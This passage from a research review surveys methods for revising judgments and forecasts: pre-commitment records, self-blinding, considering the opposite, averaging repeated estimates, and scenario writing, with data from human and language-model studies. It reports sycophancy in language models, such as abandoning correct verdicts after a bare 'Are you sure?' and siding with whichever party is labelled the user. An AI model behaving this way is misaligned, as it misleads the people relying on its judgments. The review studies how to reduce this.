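The model should lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. But when its answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after contrary advice. In this example, a fall that large would leave the model at about 37% and make it switch. Supporting advice raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount, so Gemma overreacted mainly to contrary advice.

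The clearest sign of overreaction was Gemma's response to an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%. That is chance level on a two-option question, so the adviser should have had no influence. When it disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. The ideal calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, although the model was told that both had learned from the same data. It also measures whether confidence moved by the right amount, not whether the final answers were more accurate.

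### Reconsidering a safety rating

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their tasks included judging whether chatbot replies were safe and spotting toxic or machine-written text. The mildest of several follow-ups was "Are you sure about that assessment? Please reconsider carefully", worded slightly differently for each task.

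After one such request, the models changed 14.0% of their two-way verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, and 0.5% of their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, counting only moves of at least two points. Both figures cover all the tasks, not just safety. When the experimenters repeated the original question instead, the models changed about 5.5% of two-way verdicts and 2.9% of ratings, averaged over the tasks. The request therefore seems to have changed more two-way verdicts than chance would, but fewer ratings than asking afresh did. The result for ratings would fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model tended to keep its answer when it could see it. The comparison is rough, because the experimenters repeated each question ten times and may have counted a change in any of the ten.

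For each of the five scripted kinds of challenge, including "Are you sure?", between 56% and 63% of changed verdicts moved away from the correct label. If 60% of the 14 changes per hundred verdicts were for the worse, the question would have produced about eight new errors and six corrections. The 56% to 63% range probably includes conversations that repeated the challenge, so it is weaker evidence about asking once. For safety ratings, the labels record human judgments of the replies, not harm that later occurred.

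On the three collections of safety judgments, between 45% and 55% of the changed two-way verdicts moved towards "unsafe", so the request did not simply make the models stricter. *Jagged Judges* selected borderline cases, which raised the rates of change. On a more typical sample from one of the safety collections, repeated requests of this kind changed 19.6% of two-way verdicts, compared with 28.0% on the borderline sample.

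### Hiding whose side the user is on

If a model gives too much weight to what the user wants, one remedy is to get a judgment from a copy that doesn't know what that is. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried this on 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over washing up. The prompt always contained both parties' accounts in full. They swapped which account they labelled as the user's and which came first, then asked the model to choose a side.

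Labelling a party as the user rather than the opponent multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would side with that party by about 11,000 on average. When instructed not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 was instead biased against the user by a factor of about 380. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, remained strongly biased towards the user whatever the instruction.

For self-blinding, the experimenters asked the same model for a verdict in a fresh conversation, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They then gave this blind verdict to the original model, which made the final decision. GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. Both were much less biased than under any instruction, but still somewhat favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of blind verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Treating the blind verdict as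 final would remove this bias, since the labels hide which party is the user.

A fresh conversation seems to be essential. In a second test, the models made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about race and gender. This information shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 units on a log-odds scale. Asking it to answer as if it didn't have the information widened the gap from its blind answers, those given without the information, to 9.24. Giving it an edited description in the same conversation still left a gap of 7.25. Only the verdict of a blind copy reduced the gap below the original 3.85.

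These experiments measured consistency, because the disputes had no agreed right answer, and they tested the effect of knowing the user's side rather than the effect of challenging an earlier answer. The equivalent for a challenged forecast would be to give a fresh copy of the model the question and any facts the challenger supplied, but not the objection or the first forecast. If the challenger supplied no facts, the copy would just make another independent forecast, which is all a bare objection warrants. But the models can't yet manage this procedure alone. In the disputes, they rarely consulted a blind copy to correct their bias, and when they did, they often left out information it needed.

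### Recording the evidence before the challenge

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, keeps the original model but makes it commit itself before it reads any criticism. The model lists the main claims in its work, the evidence for each, such as a test that the program passed, and its confidence from 0 to 1. When the user replies, the model finds the claims that the reply concerns and follows a rule:

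- If its confidence was at least 0.5 and the objection is vague, it keeps the work and asks what failed.
- If its confidence was at least 0.5 and the objection is specific, it checks the reported fault and revises only if the check finds an error.
- If its confidence was below 0.5, it asks for details when the objection is vague and fixes the claim when the objection is specific.

Bui tested the method on 20 reports and calculations, each with five Gemini models, for 100 trials. Fifteen of the drafts met the requirements and received mistaken criticism. The other five were flawed and received a valid correction. This makes it possible to count directly how often the models repaired flawed drafts and how often they damaged acceptable ones.

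| Procedure | Good drafts spoiled, of 75 | Flawed drafts repaired, of 25 | Good drafts afterwards, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 | 24 | 58 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 | 24 | 65 |
| Record written before, without confidence figures | 32 | 23 | 66 |
| Record written before, with confidence figures | 9 | 23 | 89 |

Without a record, the repair rate was 96% and the damage rate 54.7%. By the earlier formula, the net gain was (25% × 96%) − (75% × 54.7%) = 24 − 41 = −17 points, so revising left fewer good drafts than before. At these rates, revising would help only if more than about 36% of the drafts were flawed. When the models wrote the full record in advance, the damage rate fell to 12% and revising produced a net gain of 14 points. Most of this benefit disappeared when they wrote the same record after reading the criticism, so the record's timing mattered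 as well as its content.

The repair rate was high because the flawed drafts came with valid corrections, which a bare "Are you sure?" would not provide. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, gained nothing on this test. It spoiled none of its 15 good drafts without the record and one with it.

In a larger test on computer code, a user complained without naming any fault. This lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met a requirement, so the complaint did not help them tell good work from bad. Without a record, the models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement had been met. With the record and a rule to keep confident claims when an objection is vague, they reversed one in 6,130. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the rule directly covers this kind of complaint. Still, neither the rule nor the record was enough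 on its own.

A better test of judgment used 476 very hard academic questions, half with a hint that wrongly disputed a correct answer and half with a hint that identified a real error. Bui averaged the share of bad hints that the models resisted and the share of good hints that they accepted. The method raised this average by 6 to 7 points in each of four models. Telling the models to be stubborn also made them resist more bad hints, but it made them reject more good ones too.

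The record can also preserve a mistake if the first judgment was only a guess. On financial calculations, smaller models often started with a wrong figure, so keeping the recorded figure after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy.

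## Asking for reasons the first answer is wrong

The method called "consider the opposite" has people come up with reasons their own first answer might be wrong, without anyone disagreeing with them. For example, a forecaster who puts a drug's chance of approval at 80% would write down why the regulator might refuse before giving a final figure. An objection like "I don't think so" expresses doubt but gives no reasons for it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, credit Francis Bacon with first noting that people overlook possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe.

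### Reasons for and against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer, which took about three minutes per question.

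| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

This experiment scored accuracy, so we can compare the gain from listing reasons with the gain from crude corrections. Lowering every probability by 9.1 points would have improved the Brier score by 0.091², or about 0.008, to 0.238. A perfect rescaling, which replaced each stated probability with the share of answers given that probability that were right, would have brought it to 0.224. Listing reasons did better than either. The extra gain came from more correct answers and a sharper separation of right answers from wrong ones, but neither change was significant by itself. The experiment is good evidence that listing reasons reduced overconfidence, but weaker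 evidence that it added insight into particular questions.

It also wasn't a true second pass, because people listed their reasons before choosing an answer. They always did so in the second half of the session, when practice might have helped them. A further experiment with 200 volunteers came closer to a second pass. After 30 ordinary questions, each person answered 30 more by choosing an answer, writing a reason and then stating a probability.

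| Reason requested | Overconfidence, in points | Reliability part of the Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting it | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons helped, because reliability improved significantly only in the group that wrote contradicting reasons alone. But the group that wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same amount, 0.006, and the tests compared each group with its own earlier answers rather than with the other groups. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, support the conclusion better because their reliability did not improve. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people had to give both kinds of reason, the contradicting one often only qualified the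 supporting one.

Practice does not seem to explain the results, because reliability showed no trend across successive sets of ten questions. Effort does not seem to explain them either, because it should also have helped the people who wrote supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues suggest that these people gained nothing because they were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a contradicting reason was harder. The main analysis excluded eleven people who wrote mostly supporting reasons when asked for contradicting ones, but including them did not change the result.

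### Compared with a request to be fair

Nobody in those experiments received a general request to be careful. Lord and colleagues included such a request for comparison in two experiments, with 150 participants in all. In one, people with firm views on the death penalty read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one with evidence that it does and one with evidence that it doesn't. Such people tend to find more fault with the study that contradicts their view, and can become surer of that view after reading both.

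In one experiment, some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The other experiment concerned impressions of personality. Someone checking whether a stranger is an extrovert, for example, tends to ask questions that an extrovert would answer with a yes. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

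This experiment directly compares a generic request with a contrastive one. Both instructions aim to reduce bias, but only the contrastive one gives people a specific comparison to make. Motivation probably doesn't explain the difference, because the request to be fair made it even more obvious to participants what the experimenters wanted.

Koriat and colleagues cite a similar pattern in research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. Urging people to work harder or warning them about the bias did not reduce it. The bias fell greatly when people wrote a short explanation of how an event that did not happen could have happened.

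Lord and colleagues measured how people evaluated evidence, what they believed and how they tested an impression, but not whether their beliefs became more accurate. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty could judge the studies even-handedly and still reach the wrong conclusion about deterrence.

### What the request changes

The usual explanation is that people search their memory selectively. According to Koriat and colleagues, people first search for evidence until they choose an answer, then review that evidence to decide how confident to be. Bias can enter at either stage. Once people lean towards an answer, they recall supporting facts more easily and give too little weight to contradicting ones. Asking for contradicting reasons prompts them to look for evidence they missed in the first search.

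Research on anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, supports this account. Someone who has just seen a high price for a used car thinks of features that would justify it, and so estimates higher. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that such an anchor had less effect when they asked experts to list arguments against it. In a second experiment, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the counter-arguments pulled estimates back without stopping the anchor from working.

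One result from the quiz experiments fits less well with the idea that people weigh the new reasons carefully. In the first experiment, Koriat and colleagues asked people to rate the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. Confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02).

Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for objections lowers confidence in general, while people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence. If so, much of the effect is close to a uniform shift, which improves overconfident people's judgments but would make cautious people's worse. The forecaster at 80% might drop to 70% whether the objection was a demand for another trial or a vague memory of bad press.

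*Known Unknowns* (2015) accepts that considering the alternative can reduce overconfidence, but argues that people also neglect the evidence they don't have. In its experiments, people listed what they did not know before stating their confidence. This reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did, and it lowered confidence mainly on topics where people had been overconfident. That pattern is better evidence that people actually revised their judgments than a fall in average confidence would be.

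### Which alternative, and how many reasons

Many forecasts have no single opposite. If a regulator does not approve a drug this year, it might refuse, ask for more data or run late. Explaining a single outcome tends to make it seem more likely, and Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that explaining any plausible alternative would reduce this bias. In three experiments, people explained one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event and then judged how likely the possible outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, provided that people found it plausible.

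The forecaster could therefore explain a six-month delay instead of a refusal. Hirt and Markman measured the method's success by comparing people who explained two outcomes with people who explained one. Asking for a second explanation changed likelihood judgments, but a smaller effect of explanation does not by itself mean the judgments were more accurate. Later variants ask for a second estimate to average with the first, or for an account of how a forecast failed.

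Asking for more reasons can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) told people how an event had turned out and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have gone differently. Listing ten was hard, and people asked to do so showed more hindsight bias than those asked for two, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have ended any other way. Similarly, after people learn that a report they had believed is false, those who list many reasons for a different outcome go on believing the report more than those who list only a few.

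These experiments also measured bias rather than forecast accuracy, but they give a reason to ask for one or two good objections instead of a long list. The quiz experiment avoided the problem even though it asked for every possible reason, perhaps because people could stop when they ran out. They wrote only about three per question. A language model can produce ten objections without strain, so this reversal may not carry over to models. A model is more likely to give ten weak objections too much weight.

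### Richer reflection in reasoning models

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, often checked their answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checking repeated the earlier working, much as Kang and colleagues had found in other reasoning models.

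Chen and colleagues also sorted the models' reasoning into 17 kinds of step. Most reflection was rechecking the work for errors. The models rarely diagnosed why an attempt had failed or changed their approach as a result. In one of the rare successes, a model found that a triangle with an area of 81 could not contain a shape with an area of 288. It traced the contradiction to coordinates included only for drawing the diagram, and started again without them.

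To see whether a more specific request would help, the experimenters took 62 cases in which one of the models had reached a wrong answer and failed to correct it. They cut off the reasoning just after that answer and gave the model a prompt with worked examples. The prompt asked it to identify what caused the success or failure, describe what would have happened under different choices, and change strategy where needed. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%).

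This is a large improvement on checks that had corrected none of these answers, and the experiment measured actual accuracy. But every starting answer was wrong, so the experiment could not show how often the new request makes a right answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.0% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. If the new request corrected 69% of the model's errors there, it would still lower overall accuracy if it also made more than about 10% of the right answers wrong. On MATH, an easier set on which the model solved 96.3% of problems, the same correction rate would lower accuracy if more than about 2.7% of the right answers became wrong.

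Some of the 43 corrections might also have come from trying again, since Chen and colleagues did not compare the request with fresh attempts at the same 62 problems. Asking for the cause of a failure may also have hinted that the answer was wrong. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the three kinds of reflection. Thinking about different choices in a calculation resembles considering the opposite, but it isn't quite the same as listing reasons a forecast may be wrong.

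Newer models may need less help of this kind. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with MiniMax-M2, ordinary checking was more common in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, which had not been true of the earlier models. But the model still rarely looked for the causes of its errors.

### A standard question in forecasting agents

Developers already use this method in forecasting agents, language models that search for evidence and run calculations before giving probabilities. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 past events from Polymarket, with access only to news published before each forecast date. The prompt tells the model to consider several scenarios and then ask "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong?" It describes this as a check on confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief.

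The question is one line in a long set of instructions, which also tell the model to start from a base rate and avoid extreme probabilities. The model answers it before committing to a forecast, so there is no recorded initial forecast to compare with the final one. The experiments varied the models' access to research tools and to notes from earlier dates, but kept the question both with and without tools, so they can't show what effect it has.

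These experiments do show that the question does not prevent bad forecasts when evidence is short. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it can reach 2, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Without research tools, four of the 12 models did worse than that, even though their instructions included the question. With tools, all 12 improved, and the best scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market's prices.

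Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used the same question in a system that trains a model on the outcomes of past events. Training lowered the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air from 0.731 to 0.626 on the same 230 events. The researchers tested several possible sources of the gain, including the number of forecast dates used in training and how they calculated the training reward, but they did not test the model without the question.

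Another of their experiments could be adapted to measure the effect of the question about being wrong. They saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave both collections to models that could not search for more. Each combination of collection and model produced 12,752 forecasts, enough to detect differences of 0.011 to 0.016 in the Brier score due to the articles alone. Researchers could give the same models the same articles with and without the question. A third version with a general instruction to review the forecast would show whether asking for contrary reasons helps more than asking for another look.

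## Making a second estimate and averaging it with the first

After a second look, people usually keep their first answer or replace it, but they can also average the two. The forecaster who went from 80% to 65% on the drug approval would report 72.5%. Replacing the first answer helps only if the second is better, but averaging can help even if the second is somewhat worse, provided that its errors are different.

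### How averaging reduces error

Suppose that two estimates are equally accurate, with an error variance of σ², and that neither tends to be too high or too low. If their errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + r)/2

If two estimates have equal error variance and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them removes only 5% of that variance. It removes 25% if the correlation is 0.5, and half if the errors are uncorrelated. If both estimates share a bias, averaging does not reduce it.

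Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give an example in which the true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 are both too high, and their average of 115 is off by 15. That is no better than picking one at random, and worse than keeping the 110. If the second guess is 80 instead, the guesses fall on either side of the true value and their average of 95 is off by only 5. After a first guess of 110, averaging helps whenever the second guess is between 70 and 110. A second guess that is too low can therefore be almost three times as far off as the first and still improve the estimate.

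For squared errors, including the Brier score, the benefit has an exact form:

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (half the difference between the estimates)²

The forecasts of 80% and 65% differ by 0.15, so their average scores 0.075², or about 0.006, better than the mean of their two scores, whether or not the regulator approves the drug. If the regulator does approve it, though, the first forecast of 80% scores better than the average.

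### Guessing the same thing twice

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 psychology students and published the errors from both versions.

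| Mean squared error | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guess was worse than the first in all four groups, so replacing the first guess would have increased the error. Averaging the two reduced the error by 8% to 18%. Participants had no advice on how to reconsider, and their poorer second guesses suggest they had not looked up the answers in between. The usual explanation for why averaging helps is that a person's knowledge supports a range of plausible values, and each guess is a draw from that range.

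Vul and Pashler found a larger benefit after a three-week delay, but in the replication the improvement over the first guess was about the same with and without the delay. A rough calculation from the table puts the correlation between the two guesses' errors, including any shared bias, at 0.70 without the delay and 0.55 with it in the original experiment, and at 0.80 and 0.69 in the replication. The delay seems to have made the guesses more independent both times. But in the replication, the delayed second guesses were also much worse than the first ones, which probably offset the gain from greater independence.

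### Asking for a different line of thought

Herzog and Hertwig tried to get more independent guesses without a delay. They asked 101 students in Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then estimated the dates again without further instruction. The others saw their first estimates and had to assume these were "off the mark", think of reasons why, consider whether they were too high or too low, and make a new estimate. This is a form of considering the opposite, except that the new estimate is averaged with the old one. As a benchmark, Herzog and Hertwig also averaged each student's first estimate with another student's.

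| Source of the second estimate | Reduction in error from averaging | Pairs on either side of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, plain repetition | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

By this measure, a person's own deliberately different second estimate helped a little over half as much as someone else's estimate. It made 36 of the 50 students more accurate and 12 less accurate. The two groups also worked under different prize rules, but another group that repeated its estimates under the same rule as the instructed students gained only 0.7%.

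White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found no advantage for the instruction. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the change in error on each question and taken each student's median change. Students who only repeated the task gave the same date again 20% of the time, compared with 1% for the instructed students. Giving the same date leaves the error unchanged, and the median change was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students who repeated the task. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. On that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from an initial error of about 131 years.

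In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept that the advantage depends on the measure. They argue that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real obstacle, so there is no reason for a measure of accuracy to exclude its effects. That is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't explain why the typical error fell by the same amount in both groups. The experiment supports averaging, but doesn't show whether thinking of reasons adds anything to a plain second guess.

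People can also get a different second estimate by taking someone else's point of view. Herzog and Hertwig report gains similar to those in their main experiment when people predicted the 2007 Swiss election twice, once from their own perspective and once from that of a dissimilar person. Efendić and Van de Calseyde, in *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, ask readers to make their second guess as a friend with whom they often disagree. If the friend's answer and the first guess fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging them can improve on the first guess even when the friend's answer is much further off.

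People also have to combine both estimates, but many prefer to pick the one that looks better. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) found that people were more likely to combine their estimates after being told to contradict themselves.

### The limits of one person's guesses

The largest test of repeated guessing took place in Dutch casinos. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from three yearly competitions to estimate the number of objects in a large transparent container. The prize was €100,000, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

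The average of people's first two guesses had a squared error 14% to 21% lower than the first guess and about 10% lower than the second. These errors are on a logarithmic scale because some guesses were many times too high. Second guesses were better than first ones, unlike in the quiz experiments. People could talk to one another or work out a better method between guesses, so some of the improvement over the first guess may come from learning.

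The casino data also show why repeated guessing has a limit. van Dolder and van den Assem divide each error into three parts: a bias common to everyone, a bias particular to the person, and random noise that differs from guess to guess. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging across people also reduces the personal biases. Neither removes the common bias. If σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² the variance of the personal biases, an unlimited number of guesses from one person is worth as much as single guesses from this many people:

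1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino data, after controlling for learning, the variance of people's personal biases was about twice that of the random noise in their guesses. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person would therefore be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.5 people. Even with very long gaps between guesses, that number stayed just below two, so asking one other person is usually better than asking oneself repeatedly.

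Waiting seems to help. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. The average gain from combining the guesses rose from 16–18% to about 30% of their average error. There was much more data than in the quiz experiments, but the players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

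### How the wording can hurt

As part of their instructions, Herzog and Hertwig asked people whether their first estimate was too high or too low. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, tested that step in nine experiments with 8,465 people. In one task, participants estimated what percentage of people in a survey preferred politics to sports. Before guessing again, some had to say whether the true figure was above or below their first guess. The others only had to give a different number.

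The question made averaging less useful. In the first five experiments, the average was more accurate than the first guess in 47% to 55% of cases without the question and in 46% to 50% with it. The percentage was lower with the question in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

People who make a fresh guess tend to move back towards the middle of the scale, because an extreme first guess is often partly due to chance. When they must choose a direction, they may pick at random because they don't know which is right, or decide that a number that seems large should be even larger. In these experiments, having to choose a direction raised the share of second guesses that were more extreme than the first from 29–45% to 40–50%. About three quarters of first guesses were already too far from the middle, so moving further out usually made them worse. Having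 to choose a direction did help when the correct answer was extreme.

Gaertig and Simmons mainly counted how often the average was more accurate than the first estimate, which doesn't show how much accuracy people gained or lost. They also scored predictions of basketball games against the betting market's expected margin instead of the final result. Still, their experiments give a reason not to ask a forecaster at 80% whether the figure is too high or too low, since the forecaster might move to 90%. Asking why the drug might not be approved avoids that risk by steering the forecaster toward a lower figure, which is usually the right direction for someone who is overconfident.

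### Averaging a model's repeated answers

With a language model, resampling can serve as a method as well as a control. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) collected 30 answers per question from ten models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. The models estimated quantities such as how many marbles would fill a measuring cup and how many vehicles Ford would sell in the second quarter of 2024. They also predicted Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state in the 2024 US presidential election. Their training data ended before the events they had to predict.

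The median of the 30 answers was consistently the best summary or tied for best, compared with the most common answer, the mean, and the single answer that a model gave at temperature zero. On the questions about filling containers, the single answer from Llama 3.1 70B was off by an average of 6.55 times the true value, the mean by 3.12 times, and the median by 0.49 times. The mean did badly because a few absurdly large answers can dominate it. The same problem made the ordinary mean of the casino guesses more than four times the true number in every year.

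For GPT-4, the median reduced the error only from 1.04 to 1.00 times the true value. Answering "zero" to every question would also have scored 1.00, so on this task the median did not reveal much hidden knowledge. It also did not remove bias that the answers shared, since the election forecasts still favoured the Democrats overall. In a further test on the 2025 German election, the median helped less consistently. All ten models are now old, so the huge gains for some of them are weak evidence about current systems.

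Probability forecasts leave less room for wild answers because they must lie between 0% and 100%, so a plain average is safer. For n equally accurate estimates, the averaging formula becomes

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Yuan and colleagues got a 6.6% gain from averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1. If error is the gap between forecast and outcome, that gain implies a correlation of about 0.93 between the runs' errors. At that correlation, averaging two runs would have gained nearly 4%, five runs nearly 6%, and an unlimited number only about 7%. The correlation is high partly because an unexpected outcome adds to every run's error. Combining different models can reduce other errors that runs of one model share, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains the gains from pooling 15 models this way.

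### Asking about the opposite event and other related questions

Asking the opposite question is another way to get a second estimate. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that the regulator will approve the drug and, in a separate conversation, a 35% chance that it will not. The second answer implies a 65% chance of approval. Averaging 80% and 65% gives 72.5%, the same estimate as lowering both original answers by equal amounts until they add up to 100%.

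In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation typically missed a sum of 100% by about 22 percentage points. Averaging would help with differences that large if both forecasts were equally good, but the forecasts for the negated questions were worse, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 for the originals. By the formula for squared errors, averaging each original forecast with the one implied by its negation would have scored about 0.152, no better than the original alone.

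Yuan and colleagues therefore used more related questions and combined the answers more selectively. For each original question, one model wrote the negation, a set of alternative outcomes where possible, and narrower and broader versions of the event. For example, a question about winning an election by at least 1% might come with one about winning by at least 5%. A different model, GPT-5.1, forecast each question separately and gave its reasoning.

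If the forecasts are a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, at least one must be wrong. The smallest adjustment that makes them consistent sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but makes the first forecast wrong if they are 40% and 30%. Such adjustments made all the forecasts consistent but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The full method lowered the score from 0.1517 to 0.1375 using the specially trained model, which also takes the reasoning as input and can identify which forecast has better support.

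The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts about equally. Yuan and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the second pass | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% |
| No training for consistency | −9.7% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
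| GPT-5.1 without the special training | −5.8% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% |

The related questions added little accuracy. Training the model on ten runs of the same question worked almost as well, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Access to the reasoning mattered much more. The related questions mainly made the forecasts more consistent. Forecasts for an event and its negation should sum to 100%, and with the full method the typical gap from that total fell from 22 points to 7.

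The evidence for training is also stronger for consistency than for accuracy. Given the same questions, forecasts and reasoning, GPT-5.1 achieved more than half of the trained model's accuracy gain without that training, and the remaining difference could be chance (p = 0.17). But it reduced contradictions between narrower and broader events by only 2%, compared with 83% for the trained model. The explicit instruction to make related forecasts consistent, given without the reasoning, removed every contradiction but reduced accuracy, as described above. Neither prompt improved both accuracy and consistency as much as training did, although the comparison also involves two different models.

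## Describing the best case before the worst case

A forecaster can also describe the best case and then the worst case before settling on one figure, instead of making two estimates and averaging them. The best case might be that the regulator accepts the existing trial data and approves the drug in June. The worst might be that the regulator demands another trial and rejects the application. Writing out the best case should show how much the first forecast depended on everything going well, and writing out the worst case should show what could go wrong.

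Describing the best case is different from stating the strongest argument for a plan or position before judging it, though people use similar words for both. A best case describes fortunate events, however unlikely, while the strongest argument gives reasons, based on known facts, why the plan is sound, for example that the drug met its main target in a large trial.

None of the experiments below tests either procedure as a second pass on forecasts with known outcomes. In such a test, forecasters would give a probability, describe the best case and then the worst, and give a new probability, and both probabilities would be scored against what happened. The nearest evidence comes from people predicting when they would finish their own work, and from models rating guilt and security risks.

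### Predicting completion times

People often underestimate how long a project will take, and their plans tend to leave out delays. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tried to correct this by having 78 students each write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks. The students gave the date they would finish if that account came true, and then the date they really expected to finish. The experimenters later telephoned the students to ask when they had finished.

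The realistic accounts were much like the best-case ones. They contained an average of 0.5 future problems, compared with 0.1 in the best-case accounts and 5.9 in the worst-case ones. Students who wrote a worst case described finishing 0.7 days after the deadline, but they expected to finish 1.4 days before it, about the same as the other two groups predicted. Across all three groups, no student predicted being late, but 20% were. On average, the students expected to finish 1.35 days early and actually finished almost exactly at the deadline.

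A second experiment more closely resembled a second pass. Students described how they would complete an assignment and predicted when they would finish. They then imagined, twice, that events had gone differently, and each time wrote a new account with its own date. For the 92 students whose completion times the experimenters obtained, the three dates averaged 1.84, 1.59 and 0.94 days before the deadline. The students actually finished an average of 0.98 days before it, close to the third date. But their final predictions averaged 1.79 days before the deadline, so even after imagining two alternatives, they returned to nearly the same date as in their original plan.

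The third experiment varied the order of the best and worst cases and included a group that wrote neither. All figures are in days before the deadline, so a larger number is more optimistic.

| | Best case, then worst | Worst case, then best | No scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the best case | 2.33 | 3.42 | – |
| Date in the worst case | 0.66 | 0.07 | – |
| Final prediction | 1.95 | 1.17 | 2.01 |
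| Actual completion | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

Neither the final predictions nor their accuracy differed significantly between the two groups. Students' final dates followed their best-case dates closely, while their worst-case dates had no detectable influence in either order. By a rough calculation from the averages, taking the midpoint of the two scenarios would have reduced the bias in the first group but increased it in the second, so it would not have been a reliable remedy.

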